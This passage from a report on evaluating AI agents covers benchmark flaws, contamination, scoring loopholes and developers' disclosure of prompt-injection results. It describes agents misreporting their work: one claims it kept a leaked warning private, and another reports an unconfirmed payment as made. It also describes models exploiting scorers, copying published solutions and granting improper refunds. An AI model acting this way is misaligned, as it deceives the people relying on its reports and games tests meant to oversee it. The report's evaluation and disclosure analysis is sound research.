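A workflow's data and rules also affect how an agent fails when nobody attacks it. In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), a joint test of 12 routine tasks such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages. Each institute ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed models, for 720 runs. The environments contained passwords, customer records and internal notes that the agents sometimes needed to read but were not allowed to pass on.

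The researchers scored correctness and data safety separately. In one task, a customer asked about a late laptop and pressed the agent for the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent was supposed to keep confidential. In every one of Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed the task correctly but broke at least one data rule, so their average score for task completion alone would have been 100%.

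Most runs satisfied most of the criteria, but far fewer satisfied all of them. On Singapore's six tasks in Singapore's set-up, the open-weight model met 80.0% of the correctness criteria and 86.9% of the safety criteria that applied, but only 23.3% of its runs met every one. Each run had about ten criteria, so a few scattered errors are enough to make most runs miss at least one. Across all models, groups of tasks and set-ups, the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%.

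Agents sometimes misreported their own work. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about an internal risk warning, disclosed the warning anyway, and then reported that it had kept it private. In another task, an agent said a flight payment had gone through although the website still showed the payment form, and it added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. The invoice company would need to check the accounting program's records, because the agent could wrongly report that it had paid a supplier.

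The two institutes used the same scenarios, models and criteria, but each built its own scaffold and simulated users. On Singapore's tasks, the model with the best safety results was both fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's set-up and 35.0% in South Korea's. Each set-up had 60 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the similarity of repeated runs. Scoring errors probably explain little of it, because the language model that scored the results agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of the sampled criteria in both set-ups.

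Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found that a model's general ability can also be a poor guide to how well it does a particular job. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first on the group's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Epoch then gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of the six met the standard and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

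*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. But in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), both models averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks.

Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% means a failed task, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the test runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the tested models. The October trial had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so a different employer might have found a different gap, which is also the reason for an employer to run its own trial.

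### Whether a stronger model is safer everywhere

Some of these results support the reasonable expectation that more capable models recognise planted instructions more often. In *TRUSTFALL*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 30 harmful scenarios, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out harmful actions in five. In FrontierBreach, some of the most capable models had the lowest failure rates. This is a change from the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), whose benchmark of successful attacks succeeded against agents built on all 22 models nearly 100% of the time.

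The pattern has too many exceptions for a buyer to rely on. In Cisco's conversations, GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. In FrontierBreach, Fable 5.2 had the same 10.0% failure rate as the older Opus 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in 50.0% of cases, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3. In screen-based scenarios, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6, down from 28.0% against Opus 4.5, but within 200 attempts attackers broke 78.6% of scenarios for both models.

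Part of the improvement in newer models may come from training against attacks, and developers can vary the amount of this training whatever the model's ability. A buyer who knows only that a model writes better code or scores higher on Epoch's index does not know how much of this training the model had, or whether it covered the tools in the buyer's workflow.

Greater ability can also expose an agent to more risk. In its browser tests, Anthropic counts only the planted instructions that a model saw, because models navigate websites differently. A weak agent may never open the page that contains the attack. In South Korea's runs of its own tasks, 19.1% of the safety criteria never applied to one model, in many cases because it had not got far enough to make the mistake. A better agent would have reached those steps and could have leaked the data.

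Companies also tend to give capable agents more to do. If the invoice company installs a better model and lets it release payments without a clerk because it makes fewer errors, the failure rate may fall while the worst-case loss rises.

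## What the design of public benchmarks leaves out

Suppose a research group publishes a benchmark for invoice agents. To give every model the same test, the designers have to leave out whatever differs between users, including their clerks. The benchmark would therefore not reveal a rise in the worst-case loss that depends on a clerk. Some information is lost at every step between the sample invoices and the published score.

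| Step | What the designers do | What the score no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Publish 500 sample invoices with the right answers | How the agent handles one company's suppliers, or invoices that its developer has never seen |
| Choosing a scaffold | Run every model in the same software | How the model works with other tools and permissions |
| Scoring | Have a program check each payment file | Errors the program does not look for, and how the agent reached its result |
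| Publishing | Average all the results | Which tasks failed, how badly, and whether they would fail again |

### Tasks that developers can see in advance

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include published tests. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not have worked out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documented a severe case in November. The researchers gave four base models (models with only their initial training on text) a question from one of 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test questions, with answers, that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Its average score across the benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four. When the researchers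 marked every reproduced question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. The lower score probably understates the model's ability, since it might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them. Its real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and the test results can't narrow the range.

The same researchers repeated an experiment in which others had made small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 published coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Still, every accounts department has rules that differ a little from the standard ones, and a score on familiar tasks may overstate how well an agent handles them.

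Contamination can distort some leaderboards far more than others. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from two bug-fixing benchmarks and recalculated the ten best results on each. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench.

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. SWE-bench Verified had nearly reached that point by February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that solved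 every task properly might have scored only about 84%.

The successor, SWE-Bench Pro, also needed repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026), published in October, reviewed the benchmark's 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. On the remaining 642, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks, which is too small to help a buyer choose between them. The score also doesn't measure how much harm Opus 5's four failures would have done in real use.

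### When the scaffold does the work

ComtradeBench shows how a benchmark can fail to measure the model at all. Its agents collect trade records from a simulated data service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading summary rows. They have to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the unwanted rows and submit the rest. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, while a script with no AI model scored 96.8.

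Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) explained why the models tied in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, a September audit of their own benchmark. The scaffold retried, removed duplicates, went through the pages and submitted the result. The model only filled in a few slots, such as which query to run, so the choice of model made little difference.

The scorer had a separate fault. It compared the number of submitted records with the number the agent reported, but never checked whether the records were right. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. A similar scorer for the invoice agent would count the payments in a file without checking the account numbers.

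To repair the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues left all these decisions to the model and compared its submission with the true records. If the agent submits *s* records, *h* of them correct and distinct, and the true set contains *g*, the new score is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{s+g}$$

An agent that submits all 100 true records plus 20 duplicates scores 200/220, or 0.91. One that invents all its records scores 0.

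The researchers then tested each repair separately, with seven models on the task about duplicates:

| | Original scorer | Scorer that checks the records |
|---|---|---|
| **Original scaffold** | All seven models score 0.987 | All seven models score 1.000 |
| **Model makes the decisions** | 0 to 0.948 | 0 to 1.000 |

The models still tied when only the scorer changed, because the scaffold was still doing the task for them. Changing only the scaffold separated the models, but the scores were inaccurate. GPT-5 got 0.768 for submitting perfect data, while Llama-3.3-70B got 0.523 despite submitting nothing correct.

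With both repairs, eight models' average scores over five tasks, with ten runs each, ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama had collected about 83% of the records in a version where the scaffold wrote the final file, but in the repaired version it failed to hand them in. Its zero would therefore be of little use to a company whose software writes the file.

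The original tie was also accurate as a result for the whole system. A company that used the same scaffold for the same job could reasonably have picked the cheapest model, or the script. The mistake was to read the score as a measure of the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should either let the model make the decisions that the benchmark is meant to test, or present the score as a result for the complete system.

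### How much the scaffold matters elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues also audited τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its scorer compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and it gave no credit when the researchers replayed a successful run with a wrong entry in the database. But when they ran three models in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds, one model's result varied by up to 0.267 and the models' ranking changed. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

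That is weak evidence of a large effect, because a difference of 0.267 is four tasks out of 15, each model attempted each task only once per scaffold, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between models explained about nine times as much of the variation in results as differences between scaffolds did.

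The two sets of results are compatible. All three coding scaffolds left the important decisions to the model, whereas the original ComtradeBench scaffold made them itself. Two of the three models also scored above 95%, which left little room for a scaffold to help. The choice of scaffold still affected costs, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. A buyer should therefore worry less about which of several similar scaffolds a benchmark used than about whether the buyer's own scaffold leaves more or fewer decisions to the model than the benchmark's did.

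### High scores without any work

Some benchmarks also have scoring loopholes that let an agent earn credit without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for these loopholes by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2026. The team's coding agent, BenchJack, examines a benchmark's software and builds a program to get the highest possible score without solving anything. The program must start the test in the official way and use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

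BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and reported 219 flaws across all ten. The most damaging flaws were basic. In some benchmarks, the agent and the scorer shared an environment, so the agent could change the scorer's input. In others, the scorer used test results that the agent could have altered.

Fixes worked only where the benchmark's original design was sound. After one round, almost none of the old exploits worked, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds, that share was below 10% in all four and zero in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Designers would have to rebuild any benchmark that runs the agent and the scorer in the same process.

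BenchJack searched for loopholes, so its results do not show how often ordinary agents use them. Dan and colleagues found some evidence on this while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. A leading model copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so about a third of those successes had depended on copying. In the repaired version, agents have no access to the open internet, and the scorer checks their work in a clean copy of the environment.

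### What the average hides

Even when the scorer is sound, the publisher usually reports only the mean across runs. In the repaired ComtradeBench, GPT-4o came fifth of eight with a mean of 0.805, but its worst run scored 0. On the task with duplicates, it tended to get either everything right or nothing right. Zhang and colleagues repeated that task 30 times and found that the agent would ask for page 0, although the pages are numbered from 1. It succeeded in the 14 runs in which it then tried another number and failed in the other 16. A company that knew this could probably fix it with a line of instructions, but it couldn't learn of the problem from the mean alone.

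The same problem affected GPT-5, a stronger model. Its average score of 0.930 was close to Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.924, but its worst run scored 0, while Haiku never scored below 0.787. However, 72% of GPT-5's runs scored 0.9 or above, compared with 60% of Haiku's. A company might therefore prefer GPT-5 if it checks every result and Haiku if it checks none.

These results are the worst of 50 runs against random faults, and a deliberate attack could do more damage. Benchmarks for agents that do security work have a similar gap. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) notes that they usually report a single run or a mean. The paper found no benchmark that measures both whether these agents are effective and whether they are safe to deploy.

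### What full run records show

A run record, or log, contains the agent's instructions, every step it took, the replies from its tools and its final answer. Reading these records can show that a score is too low as well as too high. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues studied records from 13 agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. Language models flagged suspicious results, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an answer marked correct that broke the airline's policy, unclear instructions for the simulated customer, or errors in the database.

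Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 (five successes in five runs) from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is an average of 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so the agents had reliably solved almost none of the 25 faulty tasks, which did little except lower the score. The corrected score may be slightly too high, because the researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which makes faults that help agents harder to find.

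The records also showed differences between models that the score did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to make an exception to company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but for an invoice agent that deals with insistent suppliers, this comparison is more useful than the published score.

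Benchmarks can also give credit for work the agent didn't do. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues audited 2,385 run records from 15 benchmarks. In Frontier Science, a test of scientific reasoning, they judged that 331 of 494 successful runs had earned misleading credit, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. In a smaller, hand-labelled sample, runs that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, and the others 0.403. In WildClawBench, an empty submission received full marks.

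The rate for Frontier Science doesn't apply to benchmarks in general. Several of the other groups of records had no such cases, and for five benchmarks the researchers had deliberately picked suspicious runs. Finding the right paper is also a useful skill, and a company that wanted a research assistant might count those runs as successes. To decide for itself, the company would need the records, because whoever calculated the score has already chosen how to count those runs.

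Reading records takes time, and the language models that help with it make mistakes. Shao and colleagues' automatic judge missed nine of 38 copied solutions in a hand-labelled sample. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few records closely is still worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. That seems right for a benchmark like τ-bench, where extra runs would only have measured the faulty tasks more precisely.

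### Public, private and hybrid benchmarks

Many of these faults were discovered because the benchmarks were public. Outsiders could read the tasks in τ-bench and the code of SWE-bench Pro, rerun them and publish corrections. A private test might have the same faults without anyone outside knowing.

Public benchmarks are also cheap for their users and give every model the same tasks. Dan and colleagues needed 23 engineers and 404 hours to review and repair the flagged tasks in one benchmark, which few accounts departments could afford. A company with ten candidate models can use published scores to drop the weakest before running its own tests. Even SWE-Bench Pro V2 can help with this, because cheaper and open-weight systems score between 87.2% and 97.5% on it, and the differences are wider on its 51 hardest tasks. It can also help a company check updates, because if an updated agent fails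 a task that all recent systems solve, something has probably gone wrong with the update.

Secrecy protects a test from contamination but makes it harder to trust. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark's design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Its content (the questions, the answers and the rules for marking and averaging) would stay private and change regularly. They model this on the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

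The case for keeping test content private rests partly on economic theory. In models where one party sets a test and another prepares for it, uncertainty about the test gives candidates more reason to improve across the board, because they can't concentrate only on what they know will be rewarded. AI developers could also retain questions more easily than students can, since a tester has to send each question to the developer's servers, where it could be stored. Questions therefore don't stay private for long unless testers replace them.

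When a test is wholly private, outsiders can't check whether the questions are sound, whether the scorer works or whether some developers had an advantage. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to AI developers. Its clients might receive data that resembles the test, even if nobody intended to cheat, and outsiders couldn't measure the effect.

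The hybrid would only reduce this problem, because Truong and colleagues count the marking rule as content. ComtradeBench's scorer had categories called "correctness" and "completeness", which would have looked convincing in a published design. The fault appeared only when the researchers gave the scorer invented records. A hybrid benchmark therefore also needs independent auditors who can see the private part. Kirgis and colleagues similarly suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to run records.

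### What a better benchmark can and cannot repair

Designers already know how to fix most of these faults. They can write new questions to limit contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by asking three leading models to reconstruct missing answer options, which is hard without having memorised the question. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmark questions. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose updating security benchmarks like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Designers can also check results against the truth, prevent the agent from accessing the scorer, test several scaffolds, and publish the run records and the spread of results along with the mean.

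A benchmark with new questions, a perfect scorer and accurately reported averages still doesn't test the user's own workflow. Suppose the imaginary invoice benchmark has all three, but credit notes make up 10% of its tasks and 40% of the invoice company's.

| | Ordinary invoices | Credit notes | Benchmark average | Average at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 98% | 60% | 94.2% | 82.8% |
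| Agent B | 94% | 90% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

Agent A wins on the benchmark but loses by almost ten points at the company, although every measurement is correct. If the designers publish separate results for each kind of task, the company can recalculate the average for its own mix. It can't adjust for conditions the benchmark never varied, such as its approval limit, its connection to the accounting program or the habits of its suppliers. In Epoch AI's trial on its own work, two models with nearly equal benchmark results were 17 points apart, which suggests that such differences can be large.

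The gap is wider for the worst case. Designers could add attackers to the invoice benchmark, but they would have to guess what those attackers can send, what the agent can do in response and how much each successful attack would cost the company. The company could supply the answers by publishing its supplier register, permissions and payment rules as a test environment. But developers could then train on that environment, and anyone planning to defraud the company could practise in it.

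## Why worst-case figures are rarely published

A company that keeps its payment rules private can still ask what the developer of its model has measured. Developers usually release a model with a system card (Google calls it a model card), which reports their tests. Some cards give success rates for hundreds of repeated attacks, while others give no attack figures.

### What four developers disclose

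Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, the source of the fixed-set and Shade figures given earlier, is the most detailed of those compared here. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, lists a section on prompt injection in that card too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which appeared two days after the Fable 5.1 card, includes a test with attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The attacks' estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

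VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" for Gemini 3 but gave no absolute success rates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for its approach to safety evaluation. Google DeepMind says its separate safety reports contain the full results, but according to a second VentureBeat comparison, in June, the red-teaming in those reports does not cover prompt injection. VentureBeat also found no system card from Meta for a closed model. Meta had instead tested its protective filters on the public benchmark AgentDojo, where they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

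| | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Google: Gemini 3 and 3.1 (to February 2026) | Meta: Llama filters (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success by environment | Separate rates for coding, screen-based tasks and tool calls | One combined rate for the same three, plus a test with emails | No rates | One benchmark |
| Success by number of attempts | 1, 10, 15 and 200 | 1, 10 and 15 | No | No |
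| With and without safeguards | Both, for coding | Only with safeguards in Gray Swan's test | No | Both |
| Adaptive or static attacks | Both | Both | Not stated | A public benchmark |
| Outside testers | Gray Swan, METR | Gray Swan and others | Four organisations, but no attack rates | No outside bounty found |

These comparisons go out of date quickly. In June, VentureBeat found only one score from OpenAI, for known attacks in one environment. By September, OpenAI had added an outside test and results for repeated attempts. The Google column may not be accurate for Gemini 4 either.

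OpenAI has tested agents on a problem close to the invoice company's. At the end of September, it added results for dots, which are agents built on GPT-6 Astra that handle recurring work and read new emails as they arrive. An automated attacker wrote emails meant to make the agents disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. Each of 100 runs contained 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, the attacker revised one email after each failure, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

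If the attempts were independent, the second result implies an upper limit of about 0.1% on the success rate, by the rule of three. But the attempts came from only 100 chains of revisions, so a more cautious reading is that up to 3% of such chains might succeed. The attacker was a version of GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model to resist attacks, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red does not.

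Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios, but wrote that it was still addressing known vulnerabilities. It published success rates of zero for the automated tests but no success rate for the human tests, which were probably closer to the worst case. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, even with the confirmation rules in place, in another test that had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but no prompt injection.

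Companies that sell finished agents often disclose even less. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. The vendor of an invoice agent may therefore be able to offer only the developer's model card, which describes a different scaffold.

### Different units and different attackers

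The best-documented reason for the gaps is that developers have not agreed on a measure. VentureBeat identifies the lack of an industry standard as the root of the problem, and the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show its effect. OpenAI reports that the model has a 96.23% success rate in defending against indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the same result as a 3.77% attack success rate, citing an August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The 27.0% in Gray Swan's test is not directly comparable with either figure because the test uses different attacks and allows 15 attempts.

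A robustness score can also make a decline look small. OpenAI's score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI has since retired that test as saturated, which makes long-term comparison harder.

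Secondary reports add to the confusion. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) credits the score for this cheaper model to a blog called CellCog and dates OpenAI's report to October 7. But OpenAI added the model to its card on September 22, and it plotted the result in a chart without giving a figure in the text, so the decimals may not be reliable. If the score is right, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra (99.79%). A vendor that quotes Astra's results but runs its agent on Sol would give customers the wrong figure.

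Even a correct figure may not apply to the product a customer uses. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own browser and office products include those safeguards, but a company that builds an agent through the API gets the model without them. Settings can matter as much as safeguards, as Cisco found when it turned on reasoning in one model.

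Developers can reduce this problem by sharing a test. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, both allowing 15 attempts and using sets of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Although the sets differ and both are static, this comparison is much fairer than the one the press could make in June. The lack of a standard explains why published figures don't match, but it is a weaker explanation for publishing none, because a company can always state its own attacker and number of attempts.

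### Candour and its commercial cost

A developer that publishes a high failure rate may look worse than one that publishes nothing. VentureBeat's June article praised Anthropic for disclosing a 31.5% prompt injection figure for Opus 4.8, but it led with that figure, the highest of the spring. Such coverage may discourage other developers from publishing their own results, though this is an inference, because companies are unlikely to say that they withheld a result out of embarrassment.

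Commercial pressure doesn't prevent all disclosure. OpenAI published its 8.5% although Anthropic had just reported 1.0% on a similar test, and Anthropic acknowledged in its card for Opus 4.8 that the model did worse than its predecessor on coding attacks. Commercial pressure may still affect which results a company features. OpenAI, for example, could present its 8.5% as a large improvement on 27.0%.

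Differences in company habits may also matter. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called that model's card a light read and wrote that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's contain. Google DeepMind's paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) described automated attacks, measures of success and scenarios in which an attacker tries to steal data. Google therefore had ways to measure attack success well before it published the Gemini 3 card, so a lack of methods does not explain its silence.

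### What secrecy protects

Developers say openly that some details could help attackers. OpenAI says its public account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna summarizes an internal report that contains information "potentially useful to attackers". It also withheld details of some biological threat scenarios from the public but showed them to selected outsiders.

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the text of an attack that still works, but not the success rate. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rates without printing the attacks, and a reader who learns that 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts still has to find an attack that works. Developers can also disclose the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the safeguards in use without revealing the attacks.

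The argument for secrecy is more convincing when a figure shows where a system is weak. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent reported that 0.1% of attacks produced a wrong payment directly, while 8% got the agent to change a supplier's bank details. A fraudster would then know to try changing the bank details. But a fraudster who practises on a copy of the agent would discover this anyway, and customers need the figure to decide where to put a check. The vendor could reasonably fix the weakness before publishing, or give customers the detailed rates in confidence and publish a less detailed version.

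The case for publishing is weaker for the invoice company's own test results. Outsiders can't practise in its accounting program, so a public list of its weakest scenarios would tell fraudsters something they couldn't easily find out. The company has good reason to show such results only to those who need them, such as its auditors or insurer.

### Expensive tests and private results

Strong tests can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI was looking for ways to get forbidden biological and cybersecurity help, so a prompt injection test could cost more or less, but few customers could afford anything similar.

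The Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that larger tests were becoming too expensive for some outside testers. The testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark around unpublished software flaws, and its chief executive said a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Cost is a documented obstacle to testing, but it can't explain why a company withholds results it already has. Useful attacks can also be fairly cheap. Gray Swan's first contest cost about 15 cents in prize money per attempt, though the organisers also had to pay for models and judging.

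Customers who run their own tests have little reason to publish the results. Doing so could reveal how they handle payments, alarm their suppliers or break a confidentiality agreement with the vendor. Many of the most realistic results probably stay private for these reasons, but this is an inference, because nobody can count unpublished tests.

Terms of service might also discourage testing. If a vendor forbids attempts to get around its safeguards, customers may be unsure whether they can attack their own agents, unless their contracts make an exception. Again, the number of results this keeps out of public view can only be inferred. Such terms clearly don't stop everyone, since Cisco published its attacks on 15 commercial models, and VentureBeat's March article cited a test by the security company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over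 several turns.

### Testers who depend on the developer

Outsiders can test a released model by paying for it, but they need the developer's permission to test one before release or to examine the developer's internal safeguards. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributed short testing periods and limited access to that arrangement.

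Some testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks to test a model. Several testers might also share one connection to it, with a usage cap. These limits weaken a worst-case test. A buyer therefore learns little from a card that names an outside tester unless it also gives the length of the test and the number of attempts.

Cooperating with the developer also has advantages. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies more information than ordinary users get, including which stage of its safeguards had blocked an attack. The companies found no jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Because they had this feedback, their result is better evidence that the safeguards work than the same result from testers who saw only refusals. But OpenAI chose the testers, set the criteria and published the summary. Anthropic likewise states that it ran most of the evaluations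 of Claude Opus 5 itself.

### What reviewers learned from unpublished evidence

METR's work shows what readers of the public documents may miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, assesses the danger from all the company's models together. One section covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR reviewed the unredacted section, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the results in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

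Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version did not overturn the conclusion about risk, but they made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

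This review was fairly light, used only the internal report, and did not measure prompt injection. It is still good evidence that a careful reader can get too favourable an impression from a long, unusually detailed public document. A vendor's summary of attacks on an invoice agent could mislead in the same way if it left out the most serious cases.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that the minor changes they made after its comments didn't alter any of their conclusions. The public would normally not know that a vetoed review existed, so published reviews alone can't show how often vetoes affect what gets published.

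The terms improved in the next review. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a similar statement about removed information.

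Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The October review shows that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. The objection about authority still stands, because a reviewer whose access depends on the company can report a problem but can't make the company fix it or publish the missing figures.

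### What disclosure rules require

Voluntary promises have proved unreliable. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the card was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later.

Two sets of rules now apply to the largest developers, and Anthropic says in its card for Opus 5 that its compliance framework covers both.

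| | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that sign the Code, which is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models | Developers of very large models, with the main duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| What they must report | A safety framework and a report on each model, with its risks, test results and protections | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
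| Who receives it | The European Commission's AI Office | The public. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may remove sensitive material | The framework and model reports. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details but must explain the removal |

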